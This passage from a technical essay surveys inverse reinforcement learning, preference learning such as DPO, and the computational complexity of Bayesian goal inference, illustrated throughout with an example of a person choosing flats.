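where E[V(s′)] is the average of V at the next step. V can be any function of the state and the step, with the value 0 after the last step. The penalty c can't be negative, and it applies only to actions that the expert never takes. If Dana chooses between the two flats for 12 months, the reward has 2 × 2 × 12 = 48 entries. The formula has 24 free values of V and 24 free penalties, which is also 48. So even complete knowledge of her policy doesn't fix a single entry. It only implies inequalities between them.

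More varied data can reduce the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied an expert who maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness, and so chooses partly at random. They showed that observing such an expert under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. In the example above, watching Dana keep her quiet flat in the second city would rule out the stored scores.

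### Choosing one reward

A program that must output a single reward needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour. Ng and Russell proposed preferring rewards that are small and that make the expert's action better than the next best action by as much as possible. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, penalising the sum of the absolute rewards tends to leave only a few states with any reward. With a limit on the size of each reward, the problem becomes a linear program.

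For Dana's two flats, with rewards between −1 and 1, the program maximises

2(R_Q − R_N) − λ(|R_Q| + |R_N|),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is below 2, the answer is 1 for the quiet flat and −1 for the noisy one. If λ is above 2, the answer is zero for both. The conclusion that she dislikes noise exactly as much as she likes quiet therefore comes from the tie-breaking rule, since nothing in her behaviour supports it.

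Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, exclude the zero reward by requiring the expert's action to win by at least 1 in every state, and then minimise the sum of the absolute rewards. They assume that the learner knows the policy but must estimate the transition probabilities from m samples. With S states and A actions, their method finds a reward that makes the policy optimal, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

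m ≥ (64/(αβ²)) × (((b − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²)² × ln(4SA/δ).

Here b is the largest number of states that one action can lead to, and α is a lower bound on the chance of reaching any given state in one step from the start. The margin β measures how much better the expert's actions can be than the alternatives under a reward whose absolute values add up to 1. If even the best such reward makes some alternative as good as the expert's action, β is zero and no finite sample is enough, because a tiny estimation error can rule out every nonzero reward.

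With A actions available at the start, α can't exceed A/S, so the bound grows at least in proportion to S/A, even though the number of states appears inside a logarithm. The bound is also very loose. For Dana's two flats, where b, α and β are all 1, it gives about 3.7 million samples at γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05.

### Keeping every reward that fits

Another option is to output all the rewards that fit, called the feasible reward set. This postpones the choice between them until someone has more information. Metelli and colleagues studied how many samples a learner needs to estimate the set, if it may try any action in any state and ask what the expert would do there. An estimate counts as accurate to within ε if each reward in the true set is within ε of some reward in the estimated set, and the reverse. They proved that every algorithm needs, in the worst case, a number of samples proportional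 to at least

(H³SA/ε²) × (S + ln(1/δ)),

and that sampling every state and action equally often achieves this, up to logarithmic factors.

When the number of states S is large, the bound grows with S². With 1,000 states, 2 actions, 12 steps and ε = 0.1, it comes to about 350 billion samples, ignoring constants.

Restricting the form of the reward can make estimation less stable. Suppose Dana always chooses a letting agent who finds her a quiet flat slightly more than half the time over one who does so exactly half the time. If rewards can depend only on the flat she ends up with, her choice implies that she likes quiet at least as much as noise. But if the program estimates her chosen agent's success rate at slightly less than half, the same choice implies the opposite. Metelli and colleagues give an example of this kind, in which an arbitrarily small error in the probabilities leaves the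 estimated set of rewards far from the true one. The same can happen if the reward must be the same at every step, or if the expert's action must win by a fixed margin. If the reward may also depend on the action and the step, small errors in the probabilities cause only small errors in the set. The program can then explain Dana's choice by a slight liking for the agent she chose.

### Testing one reward at a time

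Twenty yes/no features describe about a million kinds of flat, so a method whose requirements grow with the number of states, S, soon becomes useless. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) proved that estimating the feasible set takes a number of observations of the expert proportional to S, even in linear MDPs, where both the rewards and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of d known features. The difficulty lies in learning the expert's policy, because if the learner already knows it, the number of episodes it needs no longer depends on S.

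Their alternative is a procedure that takes a proposed reward and measures how badly the expert would be doing if that were the true reward. They define the incompatibility of a reward r as

J*(r) − J^E(r),

where J*(r) is the highest expected total reward that any policy can achieve under r, and J^E(r) is what the expert's policy achieves.

In their example, a person can eat a muffin, a cake or some bad soup, with true rewards of 1, 0.99 and −1. She always eats the muffin. A reward that gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup −1 is nearly right, but it isn't in the feasible set because it makes the cake the best choice. Its incompatibility is only 0.01. A reward that gives the muffin and the cake −1 and the soup 1 has an incompatibility of 2. The program accepts a reward if its incompatibility is below a chosen threshold.

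The procedure needs two estimates. Recorded behaviour gives J^E(r), and exploring the environment gives J*(r). In linear MDPs, to estimate the incompatibility of every reward to within ε, it is enough to have on the order of

(H³d/ε²) × ln(1/δ)

trajectories (records of the expert's behaviour from start to finish), plus (H⁵d/ε²) × (d + ln(1/δ)) episodes of exploration, ignoring logarithmic factors. Neither number depends on S, and the algorithm also runs efficiently.

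But a good score doesn't mean the reward is right. A reward that gives the muffin 0.99, the cake −1 and the soup 1 also has an incompatibility of 0.01, although the person hates the soup. The zero reward has an incompatibility of 0, the best possible score. The procedure also needs a candidate to score, so someone still has to decide which rewards to consider. Lazzati and colleagues say the assumptions of linear MDPs are too strong for many real applications.

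### Matching the expert without finding the reward

If the aim is only to act as well as the expert, the program may not need the true reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the state, with unknown weights w whose absolute values sum to at most 1. For a policy π, let μ(π) list the expected discounted total of each feature. If quietness is a feature, its entry in μ(π) measures how much time Dana spends in quiet flats. The value of π is then w·μ(π), the weighted sum of these totals.

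If a new policy's list is within a distance ε of the expert's, its value is within ε of the expert's for every allowed w. The ambiguity in the weights no longer matters, because the new policy does about as well as the expert whichever weights are correct. The algorithm finds such a policy as follows:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
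3. If the margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

At the end, the program mixes the policies by choosing one at random at the start of each run. It sets the probabilities so that the average feature totals are within ε of the expert's. Mixing makes the set of achievable totals convex, so the program can find the best probabilities efficiently.

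Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm stops after at most about

(d/((1 − γ)²ε²)) × ln(d/((1 − γ)ε))

rounds, ignoring constants, and that it is enough to observe

m ≥ (2d/(ε(1 − γ))²) × ln(2d/δ)

trajectories of the expert. For 20 features, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, which is a tenth of the highest possible total, this gives about 27,000 trajectories. The number of states does not appear in either bound. But each round needs a solution to a reinforcement learning problem, and the bound on rounds does not include the time that this takes.

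Abbeel and Ng call the weights in step 2 a reward function but stress that they need not resemble the expert's. The essay *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes them as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the program's attempts so far. The weights can therefore be useless as a description of what Dana wants, even when the final policy does as well as she does. The guarantee also relies on having the right features. If they leave out something Dana cares about, the loss grows in proportion to how much it can affect her reward.

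### Training a policy directly on comparisons

Developers of language models face the same choice between a reward and a policy. The usual method first fits a reward model, then uses reinforcement learning to train the policy, which is the language model itself. In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

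Let π(y|x) be the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and let π_ref be the model before this training. In the two-stage method, reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average of

r(x, y) − ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the original model. Developers can give the penalty a different weight, but a weight of 1 keeps the formulas short. Now define

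π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = ln(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + ln Z(x).

If we substitute this for r, the objective becomes ln Z(x) minus the average of ln(π/π*) over the policy's own answers. That average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π to π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same, so π* is the best policy.

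The rearranged formula expresses the reward in terms of its own best policy. On its own this doesn't help, because calculating Z(x) means adding up a term for every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The predicted probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

σ(ln(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − ln(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))),

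where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). DPO adjusts π until this formula makes the recorded choices as likely as possible.

Suppose the original model gives answer A with probability 0.2 and answer B with probability 0.8, and people prefer A 75% of the time. The Bradley–Terry scores must differ by ln 3, so training triples the odds of A from 1:4 to 3:4. The new policy gives A with probability 3/7, or about 43%. It still usually gives the answer that people like less, because the penalty keeps it close to the original model. To infer people's preferences from such a policy, we would need the original model too.

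### When learning a reward first works better

DPO looks like a pure simplification of training a reward model and then optimizing a policy against it. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods give the same policy under ideal conditions. The main condition is that the reward models and the policies can express the same set of rewards. Training must also find the exact optimum, and for DPO the language model must be able to represent the best policy. The result holds for any amount of data. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to train it, and the policy's own answers add none.

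In practice the two-stage method usually does better. Swamy and colleagues compared the methods on summarising text, using the Pythia family of small open language models. Both methods used the same starting model, human comparisons and optimiser. For the two-stage method, they trained a reward model, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, and ran DPO on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring summaries for each prompt. The two-stage method's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and this gap stayed roughly constant as they varied the amount of human data.

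The experiments tested several explanations for the reward models' advantage. If the extra generated summaries made the search easier, adding more should have helped, but nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference. If reward models benefited from more varied data, the advantage should have disappeared when all the comparisons came from a single model, but it persisted. Reward models that gave a whole summary one score also predicted held-out choices better than rewards in DPO's form, despite having the same training data and nearly the same network.

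Swamy and colleagues think the reason is that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. In their maze example, a learner can work out what counts as success from a few paths that reach the exit without going through walls. To learn the policy directly, it needs data that shows the right direction at every point in the maze. Similarly, a language model's next-word probabilities have to reflect how well each possible continuation could turn out. If neural networks learn simple functions from less data, then learning the reward first narrows the search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards.

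They describe the two-stage method as proper learning, with the policies that are optimal for simple rewards as the concept class, and direct training as improper learning over all policies. Learning over the larger class takes more data, just as learning 3-CNF formulas takes more examples than learning three lists. They prove that the two-stage method finds the policy in its class that best fits the comparisons, provided the reinforcement learning step loses nothing.

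Two further experiments support this explanation. When the summaries were only two words long, and so took hardly any planning to produce, the two-stage method gained about one percentage point at most. It gained nothing when summaries were scored by their overlap with a reference summary instead of by people's preferences. Judging a summary by that score requires knowing the reference text, and anyone who knows it can copy it out.

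This is good evidence for one task and one family of models. But the two-word test leaves less room for any method to improve, so it can't show on its own that the difficulty of producing answers explains the gap. The theory predicts that the advantage will vanish with unlimited data, but the experiments did not use enough data to see this. Swamy and colleagues present their explanation as the one with the least evidence against it.

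### A short reward with an intractable policy

For some problems, judging a solution is far easier than producing one. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, construct MDPs from the 3-SAT problem. Simple circuits, with a fixed number of layers and polynomial size, can compute the rewards and transitions, but computing the optimal policy is NP-complete.

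Dana is furnishing her flat and chooses a light or dark colour for each item. Each of her friends has three wishes, such as a dark sofa or a light rug, and is content if she grants at least one. She gets a reward of 1 at the end if every friend is content, and 0 otherwise. This reward is easy to compute. But if a polynomial-time rule could tell her the best colour for each item, given the friends' wishes and her choices so far, she could follow it to the end and find out whether it is possible to satisfy all the friends. Deciding whether this is possible is the 3-SAT problem, so no such rule exists unless P = NP.

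A program that knows Dana's reward exactly may therefore still be unable to act on it optimally. This is also a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the expert behaves optimally. If the best policy is intractable, Dana presumably doesn't follow it either, and a program that assumes she does may misread her mistakes as preferences.

Feng and Zhong also construct MDPs where the optimal policy is as simple as the reward, but calculating the optimal value is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. In these MDPs, the best action is easy to identify, but working out how much it will earn takes a long calculation. So in their examples, a value function can be harder to represent than a policy, and a policy can be harder to represent than a reward.

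### Which output is richer

The feasible set contains the most information of the three outputs, because it includes every reward that fits the expert's behaviour. A policy contains less, since it can match Dana's performance in her own city but doesn't specify what to do if new actions become available. But policies form a richer hypothesis class, because a learner that may output any policy has more options than one restricted to policies that are optimal for simple rewards.

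The table bounds how much data each output needs. It leaves out constants and most logarithmic factors, and the first and last rows treat the discount factor as fixed. The rows define error differently, so the table is useful mainly for seeing whether the data needed depends on the number of states.

| Output | Data that suffices | Depends on the number of states? |
|---|---|---|
| One reward (Komanduru and Honorio) | b²/(αβ²) sampled transitions | Yes, through α |
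| All rewards that fit (Metelli and colleagues) | H³SA(S + ln(1/δ))/ε² samples | Yes, as S² |
| Test of a given reward, linear MDPs (Lazzati and colleagues) | H³d/ε² expert trajectories and H⁵d²/ε² episodes of exploration | No |
| Policy that matches the expert (Abbeel and Ng) | d/ε² expert trajectories | No |

These results and Swamy and colleagues' explanation of the two-stage method's advantage are all about data. They differ from Pitt and Valiant's theorem about three lists, where stating the answer in the required form was intractable. If the program can write out all the states and knows the transition probabilities, it only has to solve a linear program to find a reward that fits. But the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of features, so a linear program with an unknown for each state may be far too large to solve.

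Feng and Zhong's result about computing time affects what should count as having learned. PAC learning requires hypotheses that are quick to evaluate. A reward function meets this condition when it is used to score outcomes, but when it is used to predict what Dana will do, or to decide what to do for her, it does so only if planning with it is quick too.

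## Inverse planning: exact goals, sampled goals or a trained recogniser

To help Dana this afternoon, a program doesn't need her whole reward function. It only needs to know what she is trying to do. Inverse planning means inferring an agent's goals by asking which goals would have made its observed actions sensible plans. The Bayesian version weighs each goal by Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) P(goal).

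The prior P(goal) is the probability of the goal before the program sees any actions. The likelihood P(actions | goal) is the probability that someone with that goal would take those actions. The sign ∝ means the program rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the program starts with a 70% probability that Dana wants to save money and a 30% probability that she wants a short commute. She then turns down a cheap flat an hour from her office. Someone saving money would do this 10% of the time, and someone who wants a short commute would do it 80% of the time. Multiplying each goal's starting probability by the matching rate gives 0.07 and 0.24, so the probability that she wants a short commute rises to 0.24 / (0.07 + 0.24), or 77%.

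The likelihoods come from planning. A common assumption is that someone with goal g takes action a with probability proportional to e^(−βQ), where Q is the time or effort required by the best plan for g that starts with a, and β sets how reliably the person picks the action with the lower Q. If one letting agent would get Dana to her goal in 3 days and another in 5, and β is 1, she picks the faster agent 88% of the time. But to find the 3 and the 5, the program has to solve Dana's planning problem, and solve it again for every goal she might have. Exact inverse planning therefore needs computation both to plan for each goal and to search over the goals.

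Planning alone can be intractable. Tom Bylander showed in 1994 that when yes/no features describe the states, deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches a goal is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, so this kind of planning is at least as hard as 3-SAT.

### Several goals at once

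Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues proved in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* that searching over the goals can be NP-hard even if the program doesn't have to plan and can look up how likely each action is under any set of goals.

They treated goal inference as inference in a Bayesian network, which is a set of variables, each with a table giving the probability of its values for every setting of the variables it depends on. In their model, each action depends on the current state and the person's goals, and each new state depends on the previous state and action. The program observes the states and actions and has to find the most probable setting of the goals.

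Inferring a single goal is easy because the program can try each possibility. It stays easy if the goal changes over time, as long as each goal depends only on the one before. Ten possible goals over twenty steps give 10²⁰ sequences, but the program can work forwards, keeping only the best sequence ending in each goal at each step. This takes about 2,000 comparisons, so a huge number of candidates doesn't by itself make the problem hard.

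The difficulty comes when someone pursues several goals at once. Suppose Dana either has or lacks each of k goals, such as keeping a cat, cycling to work or hosting dinners, and all combinations are equally likely beforehand. Each listing gives her three reasons to view the flat, for example "she wants a cat, or she wants to host dinners, or she doesn't want to cycle". She views a flat exactly when at least one reason applies, and today she viewed every flat on the list. Each viewing acts as a clause in a 3-SAT formula. A combination of goals could have produced her actions only if it makes every clause true, so a program that finds the most probable combination also solves the formula.

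### Why a rough answer can be just as hard

Cognitive scientists who model people as Bayesian reasoners often reply that minds only approximate these calculations. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that approximation doesn't by itself make the problem tractable. In Dana's case, any combination of goals that fails to explain even one viewing has probability zero. A combination at least a thousandth as probable as the best must therefore explain every viewing, and finding one is as hard as finding the best.

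"Approximate" can mean other things too. Kwisthout (2015), in *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks*, considers four meanings and argues that the problem is intractable in general under each of them. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an explanation that:

- has a probability within a constant factor of the best
- agrees with the best explanation on even one variable
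- is among the m best explanations, for any fixed m.

Under a similar assumption, a randomised algorithm also cannot find the best explanation with only a small chance of error. Kwisthout also argued that efficient approximation in the three listed senses requires a network whose variables fall into small, loosely connected clusters. That argument relied on the exponential time hypothesis, but the NP-hardness results did not.

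Hidden variables make the problem harder. If the program sees what Dana does but not what she plans, it has to add up the probabilities of all the plans she might have had for each set of goals. Park and Darwiche, in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, proved that this kind of problem is complete for NP^PP. NP^PP is roughly the class of problems that would be in NP if a computer could instantly tell whether most settings of a formula's variables make it true.

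The program could instead sample the hidden variables. Kwisthout and van Rooij, in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, analyse a method that draws random settings of the hidden variables, finds the best explanation for each, and takes a majority vote. If one explanation is best in 75% of settings, 37 samples are enough to identify it with 99% confidence. If it is best in only 50.1%, the method needs about 2.3 million. The margin above 50% can shrink exponentially as the number of hidden variables grows, so the number of samples needed can grow exponentially. The method is efficient when the margin is large, each variable has few values, and the network has the loosely connected structure described above.

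Sampling can work well in experiments and still be intractable in theory because the experiments use cases where the margin is large or the network is simple, while the theorems cover every network.

### What has to be small

In 2013 Blokpoel and colleagues analysed more fully which features of a situation make goal inference hard. *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) summarises the results. Here p is the probability of the best explanation, so 1 − p is small when one explanation is much more probable than the others.

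| Quantities that are small | Is inference tractable? |
|---|---|
| Goals pursued at once, and possible values of each goal | Yes |
| 1 − p, and possible values of each goal | Yes |
| Observed actions, actions available at each step, and goals pursued at once | No |
| Observed actions, actions available at each step, and possible values of each goal | No |

"Tractable" here means that the running time may grow exponentially in the small quantities but only as a fixed polynomial in everything else. Three yes/no goals have 8 combinations, but three goals with 1,000 possible values each have a billion, and every further goal multiplies that by 1,000. Limiting the number of goals therefore doesn't help unless each goal also has few possible values, and watching Dana for less time doesn't help either.

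The condition on p is stricter than it looks, because p has to be the joint probability of the goals and the observed actions. *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2011) uses this quantity to define the problem. If p were instead the probability of the goals given the actions, a 3-SAT formula with exactly one solution would be a counterexample. Given Dana's viewings, that solution would have probability 1, but nobody knows how to find it quickly. The joint probability also falls as the observations get longer. If the right goals give each of twenty actions a probability of 80%, the joint probability is at most about 1%.

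Zeppi and Blokpoel asked whether culture could make it easy to understand other people by giving everyone similar habits and norms. Shared customs might limit how many goals people pursue at once, or make it more obvious which goal an action serves. But every known tractability result also requires each goal to have few possible values, and they found no cultural mechanism that would ensure this. Even a set of goals that everyone shares may be very large.

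### How inference can be linear and intractable

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, describe Bayesian inverse planning as linear in computational complexity. If there are G possible goals, the program watches T actions, and it spends at most B steps of search on planning at each action, the total cost is proportional to

G × B × T.

For 800 goals, a budget of 100 and ten actions, this comes to 800,000 steps.

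This is compatible with NP-hardness because the two results use different measures of problem size. G is the number of complete goals, while Blokpoel and colleagues count the separate goals that someone may combine. If Dana can have or lack each of k goals, then G = 2^k, which is about a million for k = 20 and about 10¹⁸ for k = 60. An algorithm that is linear in G is therefore exponential in k. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar point, citing Blokpoel's analysis.

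The budget B also hides how much computation planning takes. It limits how far the program has to plan, on the assumption that the person being watched plans no further than B allows, but it doesn't make the planning itself any faster.

### People who plan only part way

That assumption is the basis of sequential inverse plan search (SIPS), which Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, introduced. In their model, a person searches for a plan until a randomly chosen budget runs out, follows the most promising partial plan found so far, and then plans again. The program keeps a collection of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan, and updates them as follows:

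1. When an observed action goes beyond the end of a hypothesised plan, extend the plan.
2. Give more weight to hypotheses that predicted what happened.
3. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, drop the weak ones and copy the strong ones.

This lets the program infer a goal even from a failed attempt to reach it. In one test, an agent in a maze uses its only key on a door that brings it closer to a blue gem, when it should first have collected two other keys. A program that assumes perfect planning would have trouble explaining why the agent made the gem unreachable, but SIPS infers that the agent wanted the blue gem and didn't plan far enough ahead. If SIPS assumed a different planner, it could infer a different goal from the same actions.

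The researchers compared SIPS with two versions of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which computes a full policy for every goal. One version saw the test behaviour in advance and concentrated its planning there, which would be impossible in practice; the other did not. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the actions, and its average computing time per action.

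| Task | Possible goals | SIPS | Full policies, no hints | Full policies, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% (2.6 s) | 92% (0.2 s) | 86% (0.1 s) |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% (0.9 s) | 33% (154 s) | 80% (7 s) |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% (4.2 s) | 56% (64 s) | 96% (2.1 s) |
| Detecting network intrusions | 20 | 87% (28 s) | 5% (1,069 s) | 100% (6 s) |

Full policies did best in the taxi task, which has only 125 states. The intrusion task has about 10³⁰ states, and without hints the full-policy method did no better than chance there because its planning never came close to finishing. With hints, it was more accurate than SIPS in all four tasks at this stage. So the advantage of SIPS is that it needs less computation for planning, at least for goals that someone has already listed.

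The test also favoured SIPS, because the imperfect behaviour came from the same model of planning that SIPS assumes. On behaviour from five human volunteers, SIPS still ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in the spelling task. Eight people also watched ten maze runs and guessed the goals. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS, compared with 0.51 for full policies with hints.

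SIPS still outputs goals with probabilities. It saves time by considering only people who plan in short stretches, and by estimating the answer from samples instead of computing it exactly.

### Proposing goals from familiar subgoals

SIPS started from a list of at most twenty goals. In the 2024 paper, the goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the available blocks could spell. Eleven different letters can form about 8.7 million strings of these lengths, but the researchers' dictionary left between 145 and 807 words in each scenario.

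Their program samples likely completions of a partly built word, using statistics about which letters follow which, instead of going through the dictionary. It then uses inverse planning to check whether the person's actions make sense for each sampled word. If someone puts I on top of N and K, the program may sample "pink". But if the person then puts T on top of P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because anyone spelling it would now have to move the T.

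A hundred people each played eight of the sixteen scenarios, typing in their guesses as the blocks moved. The researchers measured how much each method's guesses overlapped with the human ones, where 1 means identical. The program scored 0.35 when it kept two hypotheses at a time. Exact inference over every word scored 0.31, and proposing completions without checking them scored between 0.30 and 0.32. Two random halves of the human group scored 0.44 against each other, so the program matched people noticeably less well than they matched each other.

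In some scenarios the first few moves pointed to the wrong word. People often stuck with their early guesses in those cases, and so did the program when it kept only two hypotheses. Exact inference avoids this mistake because it never drops a word.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that the program was about as accurate as exact inference with a fraction of the computation. But this depends on good proposals. With two hypotheses, the average probability it gave to the true word was 0.15, which fell to 0.12 when the proposals completed a randomly chosen tower without favouring the latest move. The program can't infer a goal that it never proposes, and nothing guarantees that it will propose the right one. The method works when familiar parts of a goal suggest the rest, as the letters of common words do. In the example of Dana's viewings, a proposer that always suggested the right combination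 of goals would have solved 3-SAT.

### Training a recogniser

A program can also learn to infer goals directly from behaviour. Training data is easy to make if a planner is available. Developers pick a goal, have the planner pursue it, and record the actions together with the goal. A network trained on many such records does no planning when given a new case, so most of the computing happens once, during training.

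GRNet, which Mattia Chiari and colleagues published in 2023, is a recogniser of this kind. It takes a list of action names and estimates how likely each possible fact about the world is to be part of the goal. It then chooses the candidate goal that best matches these estimates. Because the network scores each fact separately, it doesn't have to consider every combination of facts. On standard planning problems, GRNet was faster and more accurate than a leading recogniser based on planning.

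Eve made her examples for learning to decrypt in the same way. If people's actions hid their goals as well as a secure cipher hides a message, no efficient learner could train a successful recogniser. But people looking for flats have little reason to hide their goals this well.

A recogniser may also fail when the rules of the environment change. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) wrote 18 short descriptions of a game show in which a contestant, Alice, looks for a trophy. In one, the bronze trophy is behind a red door, the gold and silver trophies are behind a yellow door, and keys open doors of their own colour. If Alice picks up a red key, she wants bronze. In another, the gold and silver trophies are behind a green door and keys open only doors of a different colour, so picking up a red key means she wants gold or silver. A program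 that plans needs only the new rule to infer this correctly, but a network trained under the old rule would probably still infer bronze.

Their program combines the two approaches. A language model, GPT-3.5, translates the description into code, and a Bayesian inverse planner then infers the goal. Its answers were closer to those of 46 human participants than the answers of language models that judged the goal directly. The best of these, GPT-4, agreed moderately well with people on some of the descriptions, mainly the simpler ones. Language models have improved greatly since then, so this result is only weak evidence of how well a current one would do.

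AutoToM, which Zhining Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies more on the language model. The model proposes beliefs and goals to consider and estimates the probabilities that inverse planning needs. If the answer remains uncertain, the program adds variables. On five benchmarks, AutoToM did better than large reasoning models that answered directly. Like the program that guesses words, it is not guaranteed to find the best explanation, but it doesn't need a hand-written model of each situation.

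### One case or a general rule

In Blokpoel and colleagues' problem, a program is given the prior, a model of how goals lead to actions and one record of behaviour, and must return the most probable goals. It doesn't have to learn a rule for new cases, as a PAC learner does, so their theorem doesn't depend on the form of a hypothesis. Any program that always returned the most probable goals could be used to solve 3-SAT, whether it planned, sampled or used a neural network.

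Training a recogniser counts as improper learning, because the learned rule from behaviour to goals can take any form that is quick to evaluate. But the theorem doesn't rule it out only because the recogniser is allowed to be wrong on cases that are rare in the data. If a network of polynomial size were right on every case, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Partial planning and goal proposals aren't improper learning, because they keep the same kind of answer and change which people the program considers or how accurate it has to be.

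The program could change the output further by predicting Dana's actions without naming her goals. Suppose her goals stay fixed and she sees a long series of listings, each offering three reasons to view a flat. With twenty goals, there are 9,120 possible sets of three reasons if each reason involves a different goal. A lookup table with an entry for each set, like the one that made 3-SAT rules easy to learn, can predict her viewings even if finding a combination of goals that explains them is infeasible. By the formula for m, about 127,000 listings are enough to predict her viewings to within 5%, whereas inverse planning is meant to infer her goals from a single afternoon's behaviour.

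## What a richer output costs when it is used to choose actions

A PAC guarantee limits the average error on options drawn from the same distribution as the training data. That is enough for a program that only has to predict what Dana will think of the next listing. But a program that searches for the flat with the highest score isn't drawing at random from that distribution. A flat may score highly because it is good or because the predictor overrates it, and the search selects for both.

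### Equal errors, unequal choices

Suppose there are 1,000 flats on the market, each worth between 0 and 100 points to Dana, and the best is worth 95. Two predictors each score 990 of the flats exactly right. One gives 0 to ten flats that are worth 90 each, and the other gives 100 to ten flats that are worth 10 each.

| Predictor | Average error | True value of its top-ranked flat | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
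| Underrates ten good flats | 0.9 points | 95 | 0 |
| Overrates ten bad flats | 0.9 points | 10 | 85 |

Regret is the value of the best available option minus the value of the option chosen. Testing average error can't distinguish these predictors.

The overrating predictor performs worse when a program searches more listings. If the program scores N random listings and picks the highest, the chance that at least one is overrated is 1 − 0.99^N, which is about 10% for 10 listings, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500.

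A low average error limits regret if the program can't concentrate its choices too much. Suppose it may pick each flat at most κ times as often as that flat appears in the data. On average, the predictor then overrates the program's choices by at most κ times the average error, and underrates the best permitted choices by at most the same amount. The regret relative to the best permitted choices is therefore at most 2κ times the average error, which is 9 points when κ = 5. A program free to pick any single flat has κ = 1,000, and the bound becomes 1,800 points, far above the scale's maximum of 100. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a bound of this general kind for policies that act over time. Its constant grows when the data covers the best policy's behaviour poorly or the horizon is longer.

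### Easy to predict, impossible to optimise

For some kinds of value, such as coverage functions, no method can turn samples into good choices. Suppose Dana can register with k letting agents, each agent covers certain streets, and each street has a weight. The value of a set of agents is the total weight of the streets that at least one of them covers. From polynomially many random sets and their values, a program can learn to predict the value of most sets to within any fixed percentage. If the program can query the value of any set, it can repeatedly add the agent who raises the value most until it has k agents, which achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

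Yet Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015), in *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples*, proved that no algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the best value from polynomially many samples, whatever distribution they come from. Their proof hides one good group of agents among many bad groups. The good agents cover mostly different streets, while the agents in a bad group overlap heavily once there are many of them. In small sets, good and bad agents are worth the same. Large sets almost always include enough other agents to cover every street, which hides the difference. So an algorithm can learn from the samples what nearly every set is worth without learning which group is good.

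This theorem holds even with unlimited computing time and any form of output, because the samples don't contain the necessary information. Restricting the learner to coverage functions would therefore not help. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes similar results for minimising convex functions, which are normally among the easiest to optimise.

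They also show that a predictor only has to be accurate on the options that the search evaluates. But its errors add up as more agents are chosen. If the predictor is within 1% on every set that the greedy method considers, their formula guarantees about 59% of the best value when choosing 10 agents, compared with 65% for a perfect predictor. For 100 agents, the guarantee is 31%, compared with 63% for a perfect predictor.

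### The cheapest flat Dana would accept

An accurate rule can also be hard to search. Suppose a developer will build a flat with any combination of features, each at its own monthly price, and the program must find the cheapest flat Dana would accept. If it knows her three lists, it adds up the prices of the features each list requires and picks the lowest total.

It might instead have learned a CNF formula whose clauses all have the form (xᵢ or xⱼ). This formula can be drawn as a graph with a point for each feature and an edge for each clause. The features of an acceptable flat must then form a vertex cover, which is a set that includes at least one end of every edge. If all features cost the same, the cheapest acceptable flat is a smallest vertex cover, which is NP-hard to find. Clause deletion produces a formula equivalent to any formula of this form if the approved flats include every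 flat that lacks at most three features, no two of which share a clause.

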